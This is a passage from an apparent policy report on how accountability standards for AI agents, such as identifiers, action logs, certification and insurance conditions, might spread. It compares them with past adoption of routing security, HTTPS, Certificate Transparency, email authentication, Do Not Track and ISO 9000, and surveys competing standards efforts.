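Gill and colleagues also proved that finding the best group of a given size is NP-hard, as is getting within a fixed factor of the best result. No method can do either quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Picking the best-connected carriers is therefore only a rule of thumb, though it did well in the simulations. The calculation should be much easier for agents, because twelve large companies can form only 4,096 groups and a computer could try them all. However, nobody knows the costs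 needed as inputs.

In the simulation, a fifth of ISPs never adopted because they faced no competition for their customers. Some ISPs could gain by switching the security off again, because this moved traffic back to routes that earned them more.

In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, the network engineer Bush (2011) objected to the assumption that ISPs always prefer routes through their customers, since several of the largest carriers had done otherwise for decades. Gill and colleagues replied on the same mailing list that they had studied one incentive among many. They write in their paper that the model can't predict real adoption.

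### How routing security actually spread

Adoption of path validation has barely begun. By July 2026, only 2.5% of networks had published the record needed for a newer form of it, according to figures in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. A simpler standard, route-origin validation, has spread much further. In this standard, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce the block, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record.

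About a quarter of networks had published such records in 2019. *RoVista* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that the records covered 48% of address blocks in IPv4, the older addressing system, by September 2023. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reported that coverage passed half on 1 May 2024. It had reached 66% by July 2026. Large content companies and consumer ISPs moved early. The Internet Society explains that, as a result, most traffic was already going to protected addresses when only a third of routes had records.

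Far fewer networks check the records. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on the system, cites an estimate that about 10% of providers did so in 2020. In *RScope*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21,827 networks and found that 2,942 were fully protected from false announcements, but only 1,127 did the checking themselves. The rest were protected by larger networks that carried their traffic. For instance, when Comcast rejected a test route, 94 networks lost access to it at the same time.

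A false announcement rarely reaches more than a third of the internet because the largest carriers check announcements, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. AT&T, one of the ten early adopters in the simulation, began rejecting false routes in 2019, and other big carriers followed. Protection still has gaps. In *Beyond the Next Hop*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) traced traffic to addresses with suspect announcements. Fewer than 10% of traces went only towards the suspect network where a legitimate route also existed, compared with about a quarter where none did.

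The simulation was right about the importance of large carriers, but the main incentive it modelled, gaining traffic, probably played little part. Networks that check routes usually reject only those that contradict a record, and treat routes with no record like any other, so an ISP doesn't gain traffic by publishing one. Publishing does protect the ISP's own addresses, increasingly so as more carriers check. Well-publicised routing failures and pressure from governments and industry groups also encouraged adoption.

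Networks find checking less attractive than publishing a record. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, says in *Routing security in APAC* (2026) that publishing is low-risk, but that operators put off checking because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. Ana's shop has the same worry about turning away customers. The routing example suggests that most shops may not need to check for themselves if the networks in front of them do.

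One authority can also get many parties to adopt a standard at once. Between April and July 2026, China's national internet registry published records for the country's main ISPs, and coverage there rose from 4% to 81%. But the largest of those ISPs are state-owned, so this is little evidence of what companies that are free to refuse would do.

### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use to load web pages. In 2015, 55–70% of page loads still did not use it. A website needs a certificate to offer HTTPS, and the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one. Installing a certificate often took over an hour, and the site's owner had to repeat the work every year or so.

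Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer whose founders came from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on a website's server can request, install and renew them automatically. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* that it had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019 and spent only about $3 million in 2018.

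About 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built Let's Encrypt into their services, so most website owners didn't have to decide whether to adopt it. A site owner could get HTTPS without knowing what it was. One hosting group accounted for 27% of the public website names with Let's Encrypt certificates.

Let's Encrypt also worked without any change to browsers. An established issuer vouched for it, so browsers accepted its certificates from the start. A rival scheme called DANE, published in 2012, required both websites and browsers to change. Neither website operators nor browser makers had a reason to go first, and almost nobody used it.

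By 2019, HTTPS accounted for 72–95% of page loads in Chrome, depending on the operating system. ISRG (2019), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the worldwide share rose from 39% to over 80% in four years.

Let's Encrypt can't explain most of that rise directly. It had issued more current certificates than all its competitors combined, but its certificates protected only 3.6% of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox. Busy websites mostly bought certificates from other issuers. Among 141,000 sites that stayed popular throughout, the number without HTTPS fell from about 62,000 in September 2015 to 20,000 in January 2019, when 30,000 used Let's Encrypt. Even if all 30,000 were new to HTTPS, other issuers must account for the rest of the drop.

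Google had other ways to influence those busy sites. In August 2014 it began to favour HTTPS slightly in search rankings, though this affected fewer than 1% of searches at first. In January 2017 Chrome started labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the warning to more pages that October and to all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 also made people more worried about surveillance, Cloudflare began giving its customers free encryption in 2014, and browsers offered a faster version of the web's protocol only over encrypted connections. Nobody can say precisely how much each development contributed to the spread of encryption, but free certificates probably made the warnings easier to introduce, because a small site that received a warning could fix the problem at no cost.

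### Public logs for certificate issuers

HTTPS depends on the honesty and competence of certificate issuers. Any issuer that browsers trust can create a certificate for any website, so one bad issuer endangers sites that have never dealt with it. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created a false certificate for Google's websites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran.

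Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers published in 2013, makes such certificates easier to find:

1. The issuer sends each certificate to public logs, which anyone can read and nobody can secretly rewrite.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The website presents the receipts along with its certificate, and the browser checks them.
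4. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't ask for.

Issuers had little reason to take part voluntarily. Logging exposes their mistakes, and much of the benefit goes to websites that may not be their customers. The services that Figuera wants to sign receipts for agents' principals have the same problem. Chrome gave issuers a reason by refusing to treat unlogged certificates as valid. It applied the rule in stages:

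- In January 2015 it required logging for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks.
- From June 2016 it required logging for all new certificates from Symantec, a large issuer. Google had found that Symantec had created a certificate for google.com without permission.
- From 30 April 2018 it required logging for all new certificates from publicly trusted issuers. Visitors to a site that broke the rule would see a full-page warning instead of the site.

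Google originally planned the last step for October 2017 but gave issuers six more months. Researchers who monitored traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, in the year before the deadline found log receipts in about a third of encrypted connections. After the deadline, logging became a normal part of issuing a public certificate. Apple introduced a similar rule in October 2018.

Logging would probably have grown without the final rule, since Let's Encrypt had always logged its certificates and was expanding fast. But issuers with something to hide would have been the least likely to log voluntarily.

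Symantec's case shows how a public record can lead to a penalty. After outsiders found more problems with the company's certificates, partly by reading the logs, browser companies announced that they would stop trusting those certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Among the sites that Aas and colleagues tracked, the number with certificates from Symantec and its GeoTrust and Thawte brands fell from about 17,200 in January 2018 to under 600 a year later. Many of these sites moved to DigiCert.

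This is the closest precedent for agent accountability because it has all three parts of an accountability standard. A certificate identifies its issuer, the log is a record that the issuer can't edit, and browsers can withdraw trust. It also holds a company accountable to people who never chose to deal with it, as Ana's shop never chose the developer of her agent.

Two differences limit the comparison. A website's certificate is already public, but Ana's purchases are private, so a public log of agents' actions would have to hide the details, as Figuera's receipts do. A log of new agent identifiers and their operators would be more like a certificate log. Certificate logs also record only the creation of certificates, so they can reveal a false certificate but not a fraudulent shop with a genuine one. Similarly, a register of agents would not show that Ana's agent had ordered three laptops.

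### Google's and Yahoo's rules for bulk email

For decades, anyone could send an email with somebody else's address on it. Three standards now help receivers spot forgeries. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the computers that may send its email, and DKIM adds a signature to each message. DMARC, published in 2012, lets the owner announce how receivers should treat messages that fail these checks. Ozment and Schechter wanted senders to make a very similar announcement.

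The email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC were optional, and many domains ignored them. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced requirements for bulk senders that would take effect in February 2024. Google applied its rules to anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders had to use all three standards, keep their reported spam rate below 0.3%, and let people unsubscribe from marketing email with one click.

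At first, Google temporarily refused a small share of the messages that broke the rules, with an error code identifying the problem. In April 2024 it began to reject some of them outright. Senders had until June to add one-click unsubscribing.

Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. EasyDMARC, which sells email authentication services, found that among 1.8 million leading domains, the share with a DMARC record rose from about 27% in 2023 to 48% in 2025.

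The timing and size of these changes suggest that the rules had a large effect, but they weren't the only cause. Google had already begun to require some form of authentication in 2022, and said unauthenticated email had fallen by 75% as a result. Microsoft introduced similar rules for bulk senders in May 2025. Google's figure counts messages, so a few large senders or spammers could strongly affect it. Senders can also comply with a DMARC record whose policy is to take no action against forgeries, so the rise in records overstates the rise in protection.

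### What made these rules work

In each case, a few companies stood between many others and something they needed:

| Standard | Who applied the pressure | Cheap way to comply | Penalty | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route-origin validation | Large carriers | Publish a record through an address registry | Carriers drop routes that contradict a record | No common deadline |
| HTTPS | Browser companies | Free, automated certificates | A "Not secure" label | About 22 months before the label covered all unencrypted pages |
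| Certificate Transparency | Chrome, then Apple | Issuers log certificates automatically | A full-page warning | About 18 months |
| Email authentication | Google and Yahoo | Email services help with the settings | Delayed or rejected messages | About 6 months before rejections began |

The penalties worked partly because they reached someone who could fix the problem. A shop whose emails bounced could change its settings, and a website owner whose visitors saw a warning could install a certificate. If a shop blocks Ana's agent without explanation, she may think the agent is broken. If she saw a message that the shop requires an identifier, she would know what to ask the developer for. Websites faced no comparable penalty for ignoring Do Not Track, a browser setting for asking websites not to track people.

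It also mattered that the tools existed well before anyone was pushed to use them. Free certificates were available for more than a year before Chrome's first warnings, and email authentication was over a decade old when Google and Yahoo required it. Google also started with the riskiest pages and the largest senders. An equivalent for agents would provide free signing tools first, then require identifiers for large purchases, and leave ordinary browsing until later.

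These gatekeepers also lost little by being strict. Chrome was labeling other people's websites, and Gmail users were likely to blame the sender for a missing newsletter. Ana's shop, by contrast, loses a sale each time it refuses an agent. This is another reason to expect the first strict rules to come from networks and payment companies, which can spread the cost across many shops.

The biggest difference is that an agent can pass for a human. A browser can always check whether a page arrived over HTTPS and whether its certificate has log receipts. Gmail can require authentication from every bulk sender, because nobody needs to send 5,000 unauthenticated messages a day. But a shop that refuses every unsigned request will turn away all its human customers, who have no reason to sign anything.

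Ozment and Schechter's announcement would let shops reject unsigned requests made in a developer's name, but an agent that claims to be Ana using Chrome would still get in. Shops can try to detect these agents, or they can ask every visitor to prove they are human, which would inconvenience human visitors.

A more promising method is to attach the identifier to something only an agent needs, such as the card networks' payment tokens. The shop then wouldn't have to work out whether each visitor was a person, though owners willing to share a password would still bypass the scheme.

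## Can users and business buyers bring about adoption by demanding it?

Agent developers need paying customers, so customers could also pressure them. Ana could refuse to use any shopping agent that has no identifier and keeps no log of its actions, and her employer could refuse to buy one.

People who choose an agent for themselves can demand something of its developer only by picking one product over another. People who deal with someone else's agent have even less influence. A tenant whose landlord uses an agent to handle complaints pays the developer nothing, and she has to deal with the agent to get her heating fixed. An organisation that buys an agent can write its requirements into a contract, check that the developer meets them, and sue or leave if it doesn't.

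Suppose an agent costs $20 a month. An individual user pays the developer $240 a year, while a company that buys the agent for 50,000 employees pays $12 million. To have the same bargaining power as that company, 50,000 individuals would have to make the same demand at the same time, and each would know that one person leaving changes nothing. The company can also afford to check what it is buying. If an expert needs ten hours at $100 an hour to find out whether the agent's logs are complete, the check costs more than four times what an individual pays in a year but less than 0.01% of what the company pays.

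### Will individuals pay for accountability?

Experiments with other products suggest that people will pay for some kinds of protection if they can see it. In 2020 Johnson, Blythe and colleagues published an experiment in which 3,000 people chose between versions of internet-connected devices, such as security cameras and smart televisions, some of which carried a security label. People were more likely to choose a device with a label, and with two of the labels they would pay as much for security as for better features. But the choices were hypothetical, and a camera's security mainly protects its owner, whereas an agent's identifier mainly helps the people the agent deals with.

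People seem willing to give up other people's protection for little in return. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) describes an experiment with 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza in return. Students who got the offer were much less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

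Ana would therefore probably pay more for a promise to refund her if the agent broke her $600 limit than for an identifier that only the shop can see. Such promises could still lead more developers to keep records, because a developer that offers refunds needs a log of what each customer asked for. Without one, people who regret a purchase could blame the agent and get their money back. The developer needs an identifier less, since it already knows who its customers are.

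### Do Not Track

The largest test of demand from people with no contract was the browser setting Do Not Track. When someone turned it on, the browser added a line to each request asking not to be tracked from site to site, and the website could obey or ignore it. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the idea dates from 2009, and the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed it in 2010, when it was floated as an alternative to regulation. Firefox and Safari added the setting in 2011, but websites did not change their practices.

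All the major browsers had the Do Not Track setting by 2012. In a survey of about 500 American adults that the search company DuckDuckGo published in 2019, roughly 23% said they had turned it on. That figure may be too high, because the sample was small and DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, but even half that share would be more than 25 million people in the United States alone.

Almost none of the users who turned on Do Not Track got what they asked for. The University of Oxford (2020) identifies the setting's main weakness as its reliance on the tracking industry to forgo data voluntarily. Nobody had settled whether the signal required a website to stop collecting data altogether or allowed it to keep counting its visitors. Users also couldn't see whether a website had obeyed, so they couldn't reward the ones that did.

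In February 2012, at a White House event, an advertising industry group called the Digital Advertising Alliance committed to honouring the signal within a year. That never happened, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP names Twitter, Pinterest and Medium among the few companies that honoured the signal.

A few months after that promise, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default setting didn't express a user's choice. They also had more to lose, because honoring the signal would cost an advertising company little if only a few enthusiasts sent it, but could ruin its business if everyone did. Unlike a telephone network, which gives people more reason to join as it grows, Do Not Track became more expensive for websites to comply with as more people used it.

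The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, had set up a working group in September 2011 to define the signal. By July 2013 the group had met in person eight times and exchanged thousands of emails. That month, the law firm Perkins Coie (2013) reports, the group rejected a proposal the Digital Advertising Alliance had made in response to growing use of the signal. The proposal would have required companies to limit how long they kept the addresses of the pages someone visited, but would have let them continue recording presumed interests, such as travel.

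The group then polled its members on whether to continue. Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt* reports that 43 members voted and 66 didn't. A small majority of those who voted wanted to continue, but nearly half had no confidence in the process. The advertising alliance left. The NAI, another advertising trade body, wanted the process to end and said that participation had fallen from nearly 70 to barely a dozen.

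By 2016 the group was hearing nothing from companies that might adopt the signal, according to a message O'Neill quoted on its mailing list. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 (Xueyuan, 2019). The final version of the specification cited insufficient deployment, as quoted in Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*.

The people who sent the signal paid the tracking companies nothing, and most would keep visiting their favourite websites even if the signal was ignored. The tenant with the broken heating is in the same position. A browser setting that let users ask to deal only with identified agents would probably fail too, unless the company running the agent lost something by ignoring the request.

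### The same signal with a law behind it

Publishers, browser companies and privacy groups tried again in October 2020 with the Global Privacy Control. It also adds a line to each request, but the line asks only that a business not sell the user's personal information or share it for advertising. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to ask for this, and California requires businesses covered by the act to accept the signal as a valid way of asking.

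In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's first public case under the act, partly because it had ignored the signal. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that failed to honour the signal, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) told businesses to expect letters.

On 11 February 2026, Disney settled for $2.75 million, the largest settlement at that point, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date* (2026). Disney had accepted opt-outs through a web form, switches in its apps and the browser signal, but none of them worked fully. Mondaq explains that the form stopped Disney's own advertising platform from using a customer's data but let Disney keep sharing it with outside advertising companies. The state also objected that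 opt-outs didn't apply to all the devices and services linked to a customer's account. Cooley (2026) lists the Global Privacy Control among the attorney general's enforcement priorities.

Disney takes in $2.75 million roughly every 15 minutes, so the payment alone would hardly matter to it. Fines threaten smaller companies more. In March 2026 California's privacy agency fined PlayOn Sports, a youth sports media company, $1.10 million for passing personal information to advertising partners without offering an effective way to opt out, according to White & Case's *California Privacy Protection Agency issues $1.10 million fine* (2026). Paul, Weiss (2026) put the state's privacy penalties for the first quarter at more than $4.22 million.

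The rules are still getting stricter. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the agency voted unanimously in August to begin formal rulemaking on opt-out signals. The proposed rules would name the Global Privacy Control as a valid example. A separate California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

The two signals are so similar technically that the law is the most likely reason for their different outcomes. The newer signal is also less demanding and has a clearer meaning, but a clearer meaning wouldn't have given an advertising company a reason to give up valuable data.

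### How ISO 9000 travelled through supply chains

Business buyers have spread ISO 9000, a family of voluntary international standards for quality management, without relying on individuals. To get a certificate, a firm documents how it works, keeps records and lets an outside auditor inspect them. By December 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries had a certificate.

A popular explanation for the spread of ISO 9000 is that European firms were the first to seek certificates in large numbers and then required them from their suppliers, including those abroad. On this account, once the standard had entered a country this way, firms that didn't export to Europe adopted it too. Corbett's *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test four conditions that must all hold for this explanation to be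 true. The results were consistent with the view that the standard spread globally in part by moving up supply chains, from buyers to suppliers.

This is good evidence that buyers helped, but it doesn't show how much of the adoption they caused. A survey can't easily separate customer demand from a firm's wish to look as respectable as its rivals. Adoption also wasn't purely voluntary, because European law made a certified quality system one of the ways to qualify to sell certain regulated products.

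A certificate suits this kind of pressure because a supplier can reuse it. A factory that gets certified to keep one European customer can show the same certificate to every other customer at no extra cost. Having paid for certification, the factory may also prefer suppliers that have done the same. ISO 9001, the standard in the ISO 9000 family that firms get certified to, had 1,611,729 valid certificates at the end of 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*.

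The same chain could work for agents. A bank might require a certificate from the company that sells it a customer service agent, and that company might require one from the firms whose tools the agent uses. But the seller might be unable to get one from the supplier of the agent's underlying model, because there are few such suppliers and each has many larger customers.

The shop that sells to Ana isn't in this chain. It doesn't supply anything to her agent's developer, and Ana won't audit it. But a company whose agents order office equipment could require its regular sellers to check identifiers, to protect itself from orders placed in its name by somebody else's agent. Buyers are therefore more likely to demand these checks from shops that sell to businesses than from shops that sell to people like Ana.

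### What companies can ask of an agent's seller

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the closest equivalent to ISO 9001 for artificial intelligence. It sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, whether they build AI systems or only use them (OECD, 2026). In July 2025, ISO added rules for the bodies that certify organisations against the standard (ISO, 2025), which should make it harder for careless auditors to sell certificates. ISO's annual survey first covered the standard in its 2025 edition.

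Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says it was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, in November 2024, and that an auditor found no problems when it checked again a year later. The original certificate covered four services, so buyers of other services would learn little from it. Even for a covered service, the certificate describes how the company is run, and a well-run company could still sell an agent that doesn't identify itself to websites.

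AIUC-1 is aimed at agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, leads its development, with contributors including Stanford, Google Cloud and Cisco. To get and keep a certificate, a developer must let testers attack its agent every quarter and pass an annual review of its technical, legal and operational controls. One of the standard's six principles is accountability, which covers audit trails, logging and human oversight, according to arc42's *AIUC-1*. AIUC-1 is much closer to an accountability standard than ISO/IEC 42001 is.

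AIUC-1 has gained support in 2026 from organisations that business buyers already know. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that runs a public registry of cloud providers' security controls, let listed companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries, so buyers can check the registry instead of relying on a salesperson. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American accountants' body, the AICPA, announced a joint certification with AIUC in October. The certification combines AIUC-1 with the security standard SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

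AIUC-1's link with SOC 2 may matter more than anything in the standard itself. A purchasing department that already asks for SOC 2 can add AIUC-1 with one line on a form, without having to decide what a good agent log looks like.

Adoption seems to be at an early stage, and most of the evidence comes from sellers. In May, Fieldguide (2026) said it was the first certified AI platform in audit and advisory work. In November, BlackLine called itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). If companies can still be first in fields like these, there can't be many certified agents yet. The auditor Schellman calls AIUC-1 "the reference standard for AI agents", but Schellman earns money from certifying to it.

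AIUC's roles are also awkward, because it shapes the standard, certifies agents against it and sells insurance for them. It would lose certification business if it failed too many customers, but it would also lose money on claims if it certified bad agents. A buyer might reasonably trust the certificate more if AIUC insured most of the agents it certified, since it would then have to pay claims on those it had wrongly certified.

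The larger difficulty is that companies have more reason to care about controlling their agents than about whether strangers can identify them or complain about them. A company whose agent might renew contracts at outdated prices needs a good record of what the agent did and a way to stop it. A buyer could also demand identification and a complaints process with a few sentences in its contract, for example by requiring the agent to sign every request it sends to an outside website and the developer to answer complaints within five days. It would probably do so only if it feared being blamed for its agent's behaviour, or if websites had started to turn unsigned agents away.

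### Insurers' conditions and exclusions

Insurers could press both sellers and buyers. Neely (2026), a consultant, argues in *AIUC $40m* that insurance will discipline agent developers faster than any governance framework, because premiums put a price on failures such as data leaks. Neely also argues that an agent that can't be insured can't be deployed, and reports that AIUC has raised $40 million.

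Suppose one company in 100 suffers a $1 million loss from an agent each year. An insurer would need to charge every company at least $10,000 a year to cover these losses. If good records let the insurer recover the whole loss from the developer or another responsible party in 40% of cases, its expected cost per company falls to $6,000, so it can offer a discount of up to $4,000 to any company whose agents keep such records. A company benefits from the discount even if no other company keeps records.

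Liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder harms somebody else, can have the opposite effect. If nobody can trace an agent that damaged a shop, the shop can't make a claim and the insurer pays nothing. With a reliable identifier, the shop could find the policyholder. An insurer may still want records to defeat false claims, but it has no obvious reason to help strangers make valid ones.

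Insurers can also refuse to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. An exclusion makes a company more careful by leaving it to pay for its own losses, but it doesn't specify what precautions to take. A condition of coverage, such as requiring agents to keep logs for two years, would do much more to get a standard adopted.

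Insurance policies that depend on certification are new. The trade website AgentInsured reports that ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, became the first AIUC-1 policyholder in February 2026, and that AIUC runs more than 5,000 simulated attacks on an agent before certifying it. One specialist company's purchase is little evidence of what ordinary insurers will require. Neely also overstates how much companies depend on insurance. Businesses often take risks that nobody insures, and large ones can pay for an agent's mistakes themselves.

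### Governments as customers

A government can press developers through its purchasing, without passing a law for everyone. In December 2025 the White House's budget office told federal agencies to ask companies that sell them large language models for, among other things, an acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The guidance implements an order against political bias in AI, but sellers could use the same reporting system for other complaints. The guidance provides nothing for people outside the government who deal with its AI agents.

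European public bodies can go further. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published optional model contract clauses for AI, and the version for high-risk systems requires automatic logs.

US intelligence agencies may start demanding identifiers for AI agents from sellers. Their chief information officer, Doug Cossa, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified way to establish the identity of agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). He wanted a common identity system for people, devices and agents, and planned to start testing tools in the autumn. These plans cover the government's own systems and don't yet set requirements for sellers.

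Developers might not give other customers what they build for a government. Cloud companies already run separate, more secure versions of their services for government customers. A developer could do the same with agents and leave Ana's version unchanged. It would be more likely to give everyone the same version if the identifier was cheap to run and maintaining two versions was expensive.

### When users would rather not be identified

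Ana's own wishes conflict. She would like to trace the agent a thief used and to have a record of what her own agent did. But she may not want every shop to know which agent is hers, since a shop that recognises her might raise its prices.

Even Do Not Track had this problem. Apple removed it from Safari in 2019 because websites could use the setting to help tell visitors apart, so people who turned it on for more privacy became easier to recognise.

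Requiring proof of identity can also discourage people from using their rights. California found that Ford had broken the state's privacy law by making people confirm their identity before they could opt out of the sale of their data, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*. A service that takes complaints about AI agents could make the same mistake. If people had to register under their legal names to report a harassing agent, some victims would not report it.

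Resistance can go far when a rule covers ordinary speech, as it did in South Korea. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. In 2009 YouTube switched off uploads and comments on its Korean site rather than comply, though users could still post by choosing another country in their settings. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean websites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, noting that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts and had driven users to foreign websites.

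Users can switch agents just as easily. If one developer attaches identifiers and another advertises that its agent leaves no trace, people with something to hide will pick the second, and so will some who dislike being watched. In the worked example, user resistance that takes 0.1 off a developer's gain does as much damage as blocking of identified agents by services that handle 10% of traffic.

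Pseudonymous identifiers would remove some of the objection, but a registry would still hold the list linking them to names, and the Korean theft shows why users might not trust a registry with that list. The list would contain fewer names if a standard required a traceable identifier only when an agent spent a large sum. Ana already gives her name and address when she orders a laptop, so she would lose little privacy if her agent used a traceable identifier for that purchase. Her agent could still read about an illness without identifying her.

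## Do competing standards divide the adopters?

A developer that decides to make its agents accountable still has to choose among many standards. For its July 2026 meeting in Vienna, the IETF listed short talks on a way for agents to certify their own identity, a scheme that ties verified identity to payments, and a verifiable record of what an agent did.

Proposals that do the same job could divide adopters until none reaches critical mass, but one agent can use several that do different jobs. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, compared work at two of the main standards bodies and found less direct duplication than one might expect. For example, one IETF group is developing a way for publishers to say how AI systems may use their pages. It doesn't cover how to identify a visiting crawler, which Web Bot Auth does, so a publisher could want both.

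### Which efforts do the same job?

There is little competition among standards for proving which service sent a request. Web Bot Auth leads, and the Visa and Mastercard schemes build on the same kind of signature.

Many more standards cover how a user delegates authority to an agent. Most build on OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without having their password. Since January 2020, an OAuth extension called token exchange has allowed a single token to name both the person who delegated a task and the software doing it. With such a token, Ana's shop could have logged that an agent was acting for her. Darinor (2026) says in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* that most agent software still acts simply as the user, although the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, argued against this in October 2025.

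Token exchange may not be enough. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume one organisation's systems and only a few hand-offs. Ana's agent might pass her request to a price-comparison agent at another company, which passes it to a purchasing agent at a third. Her $600 limit must still apply after each hand-off.

Several groups are trying to solve this, and two of their proposals are both called AAuth. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that Dick Hardt's AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's AAuth would extend OAuth. A buyer who wrote "must support AAuth" into a contract could get either. WIMSE, an IETF group on software identity, is developing a third approach, AIMS, which mainly combines existing standards.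 The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is also working on how people authorise agents. In April, a web standards community group saw a demonstration of another framework, built around the Model Context Protocol (W3C, *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07*, 2026). These efforts compete more directly than any others because a shop needs only one reliable way to learn what Ana allowed.

Agent registries can have similar names but different designs. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single company controls. It gives each agent a public entry, with separate places for feedback from others and checks of its work. Anyone can create an entry without proving who they are, and fake agents can inflate a reputation. A shop might want this feedback and also somebody to sue, and the registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed could provide the latter. But the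 two designs conflict over privacy, because public feedback is useful only if an agent shows every shop the same identifier. In May, the IETF's *BOF Requests* also listed a proposal for a session on a global agent registry.

There are many overlapping drafts for records too. Between January and May 2026, people submitted at least four to the IETF that covered logging, transactions or auditing for agents. They build on SCITT, a framework for public logs that nobody can secretly rewrite. SCITT works much like the certificate logs, except that it can hold signed statements about anything.

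### The AUDIT session and NIST's initiative

Ana's developer, her shop and the service that issued her agent's token may each keep a log, with nothing to connect the three. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes a layer that would join the events in these logs into one trail, from what the user wanted to what the agent did.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on forming a working group to do this. The request listed six overlapping areas of IETF work, including OAuth, SCITT and Web Bot Auth. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but later gave AUDIT a session at IETF 127, its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions and left half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter.

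Such a session tests whether there is enough agreement to form a group, and the IETF's leadership must then approve a charter. The SCITT group formed in 2022 and published its architecture in June 2026. At that pace, an AUDIT group that started in early 2027 would publish its first standard in 2030.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative has a wider scope, supporting industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. It has not endorsed any of the competing formats, but its advice could still be influential because government buyers often copy NIST guidance into their contracts.

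This is where the main efforts stand at the end of 2026:

| Job | Effort | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prove which service sent a request | Web Bot Auth | IETF working-group draft, already in use |
| Delegate a user's authority | OAuth token exchange | Published standard since 2020 |
| | Hardt's AAuth | Input to OpenID Foundation work |
| | Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Individual proposal |
| | AIMS | IETF working-group draft |
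| | FIDO Alliance's work on agents | In development |
| Register agents | ERC-8004 | Proposal, in use on Ethereum since January 2026 |
| | The August workshop's registry | Published design |
| Record actions | SCITT architecture | Published by the IETF in June 2026 |
| | AUDIT | Exploratory session in November |
| | Receipt and logging drafts | Individual proposals |
| Support standards across these jobs | NIST's initiative | Under way, with no chosen format |

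### What a split costs

In the worked example, starting with 40% of agent traffic was enough to bring in everyone. Suppose the same 40% is divided equally between two standards and each service checks only one. A service's gain from checking is then 0.2, which is no more than the lowest cost of checking among services, so adoption falls to zero.

A service could support both standards and get the full gain of 0.4, but its costs would rise. If they rise by half, services with only 17% of traffic will check, which is too little to keep any developer on a standard. If they rise by 10%, services with 41% of traffic will check, and adoption eventually reaches 100%. In this example, supporting a second standard must raise costs by less than about 16% for adoption to spread this way.

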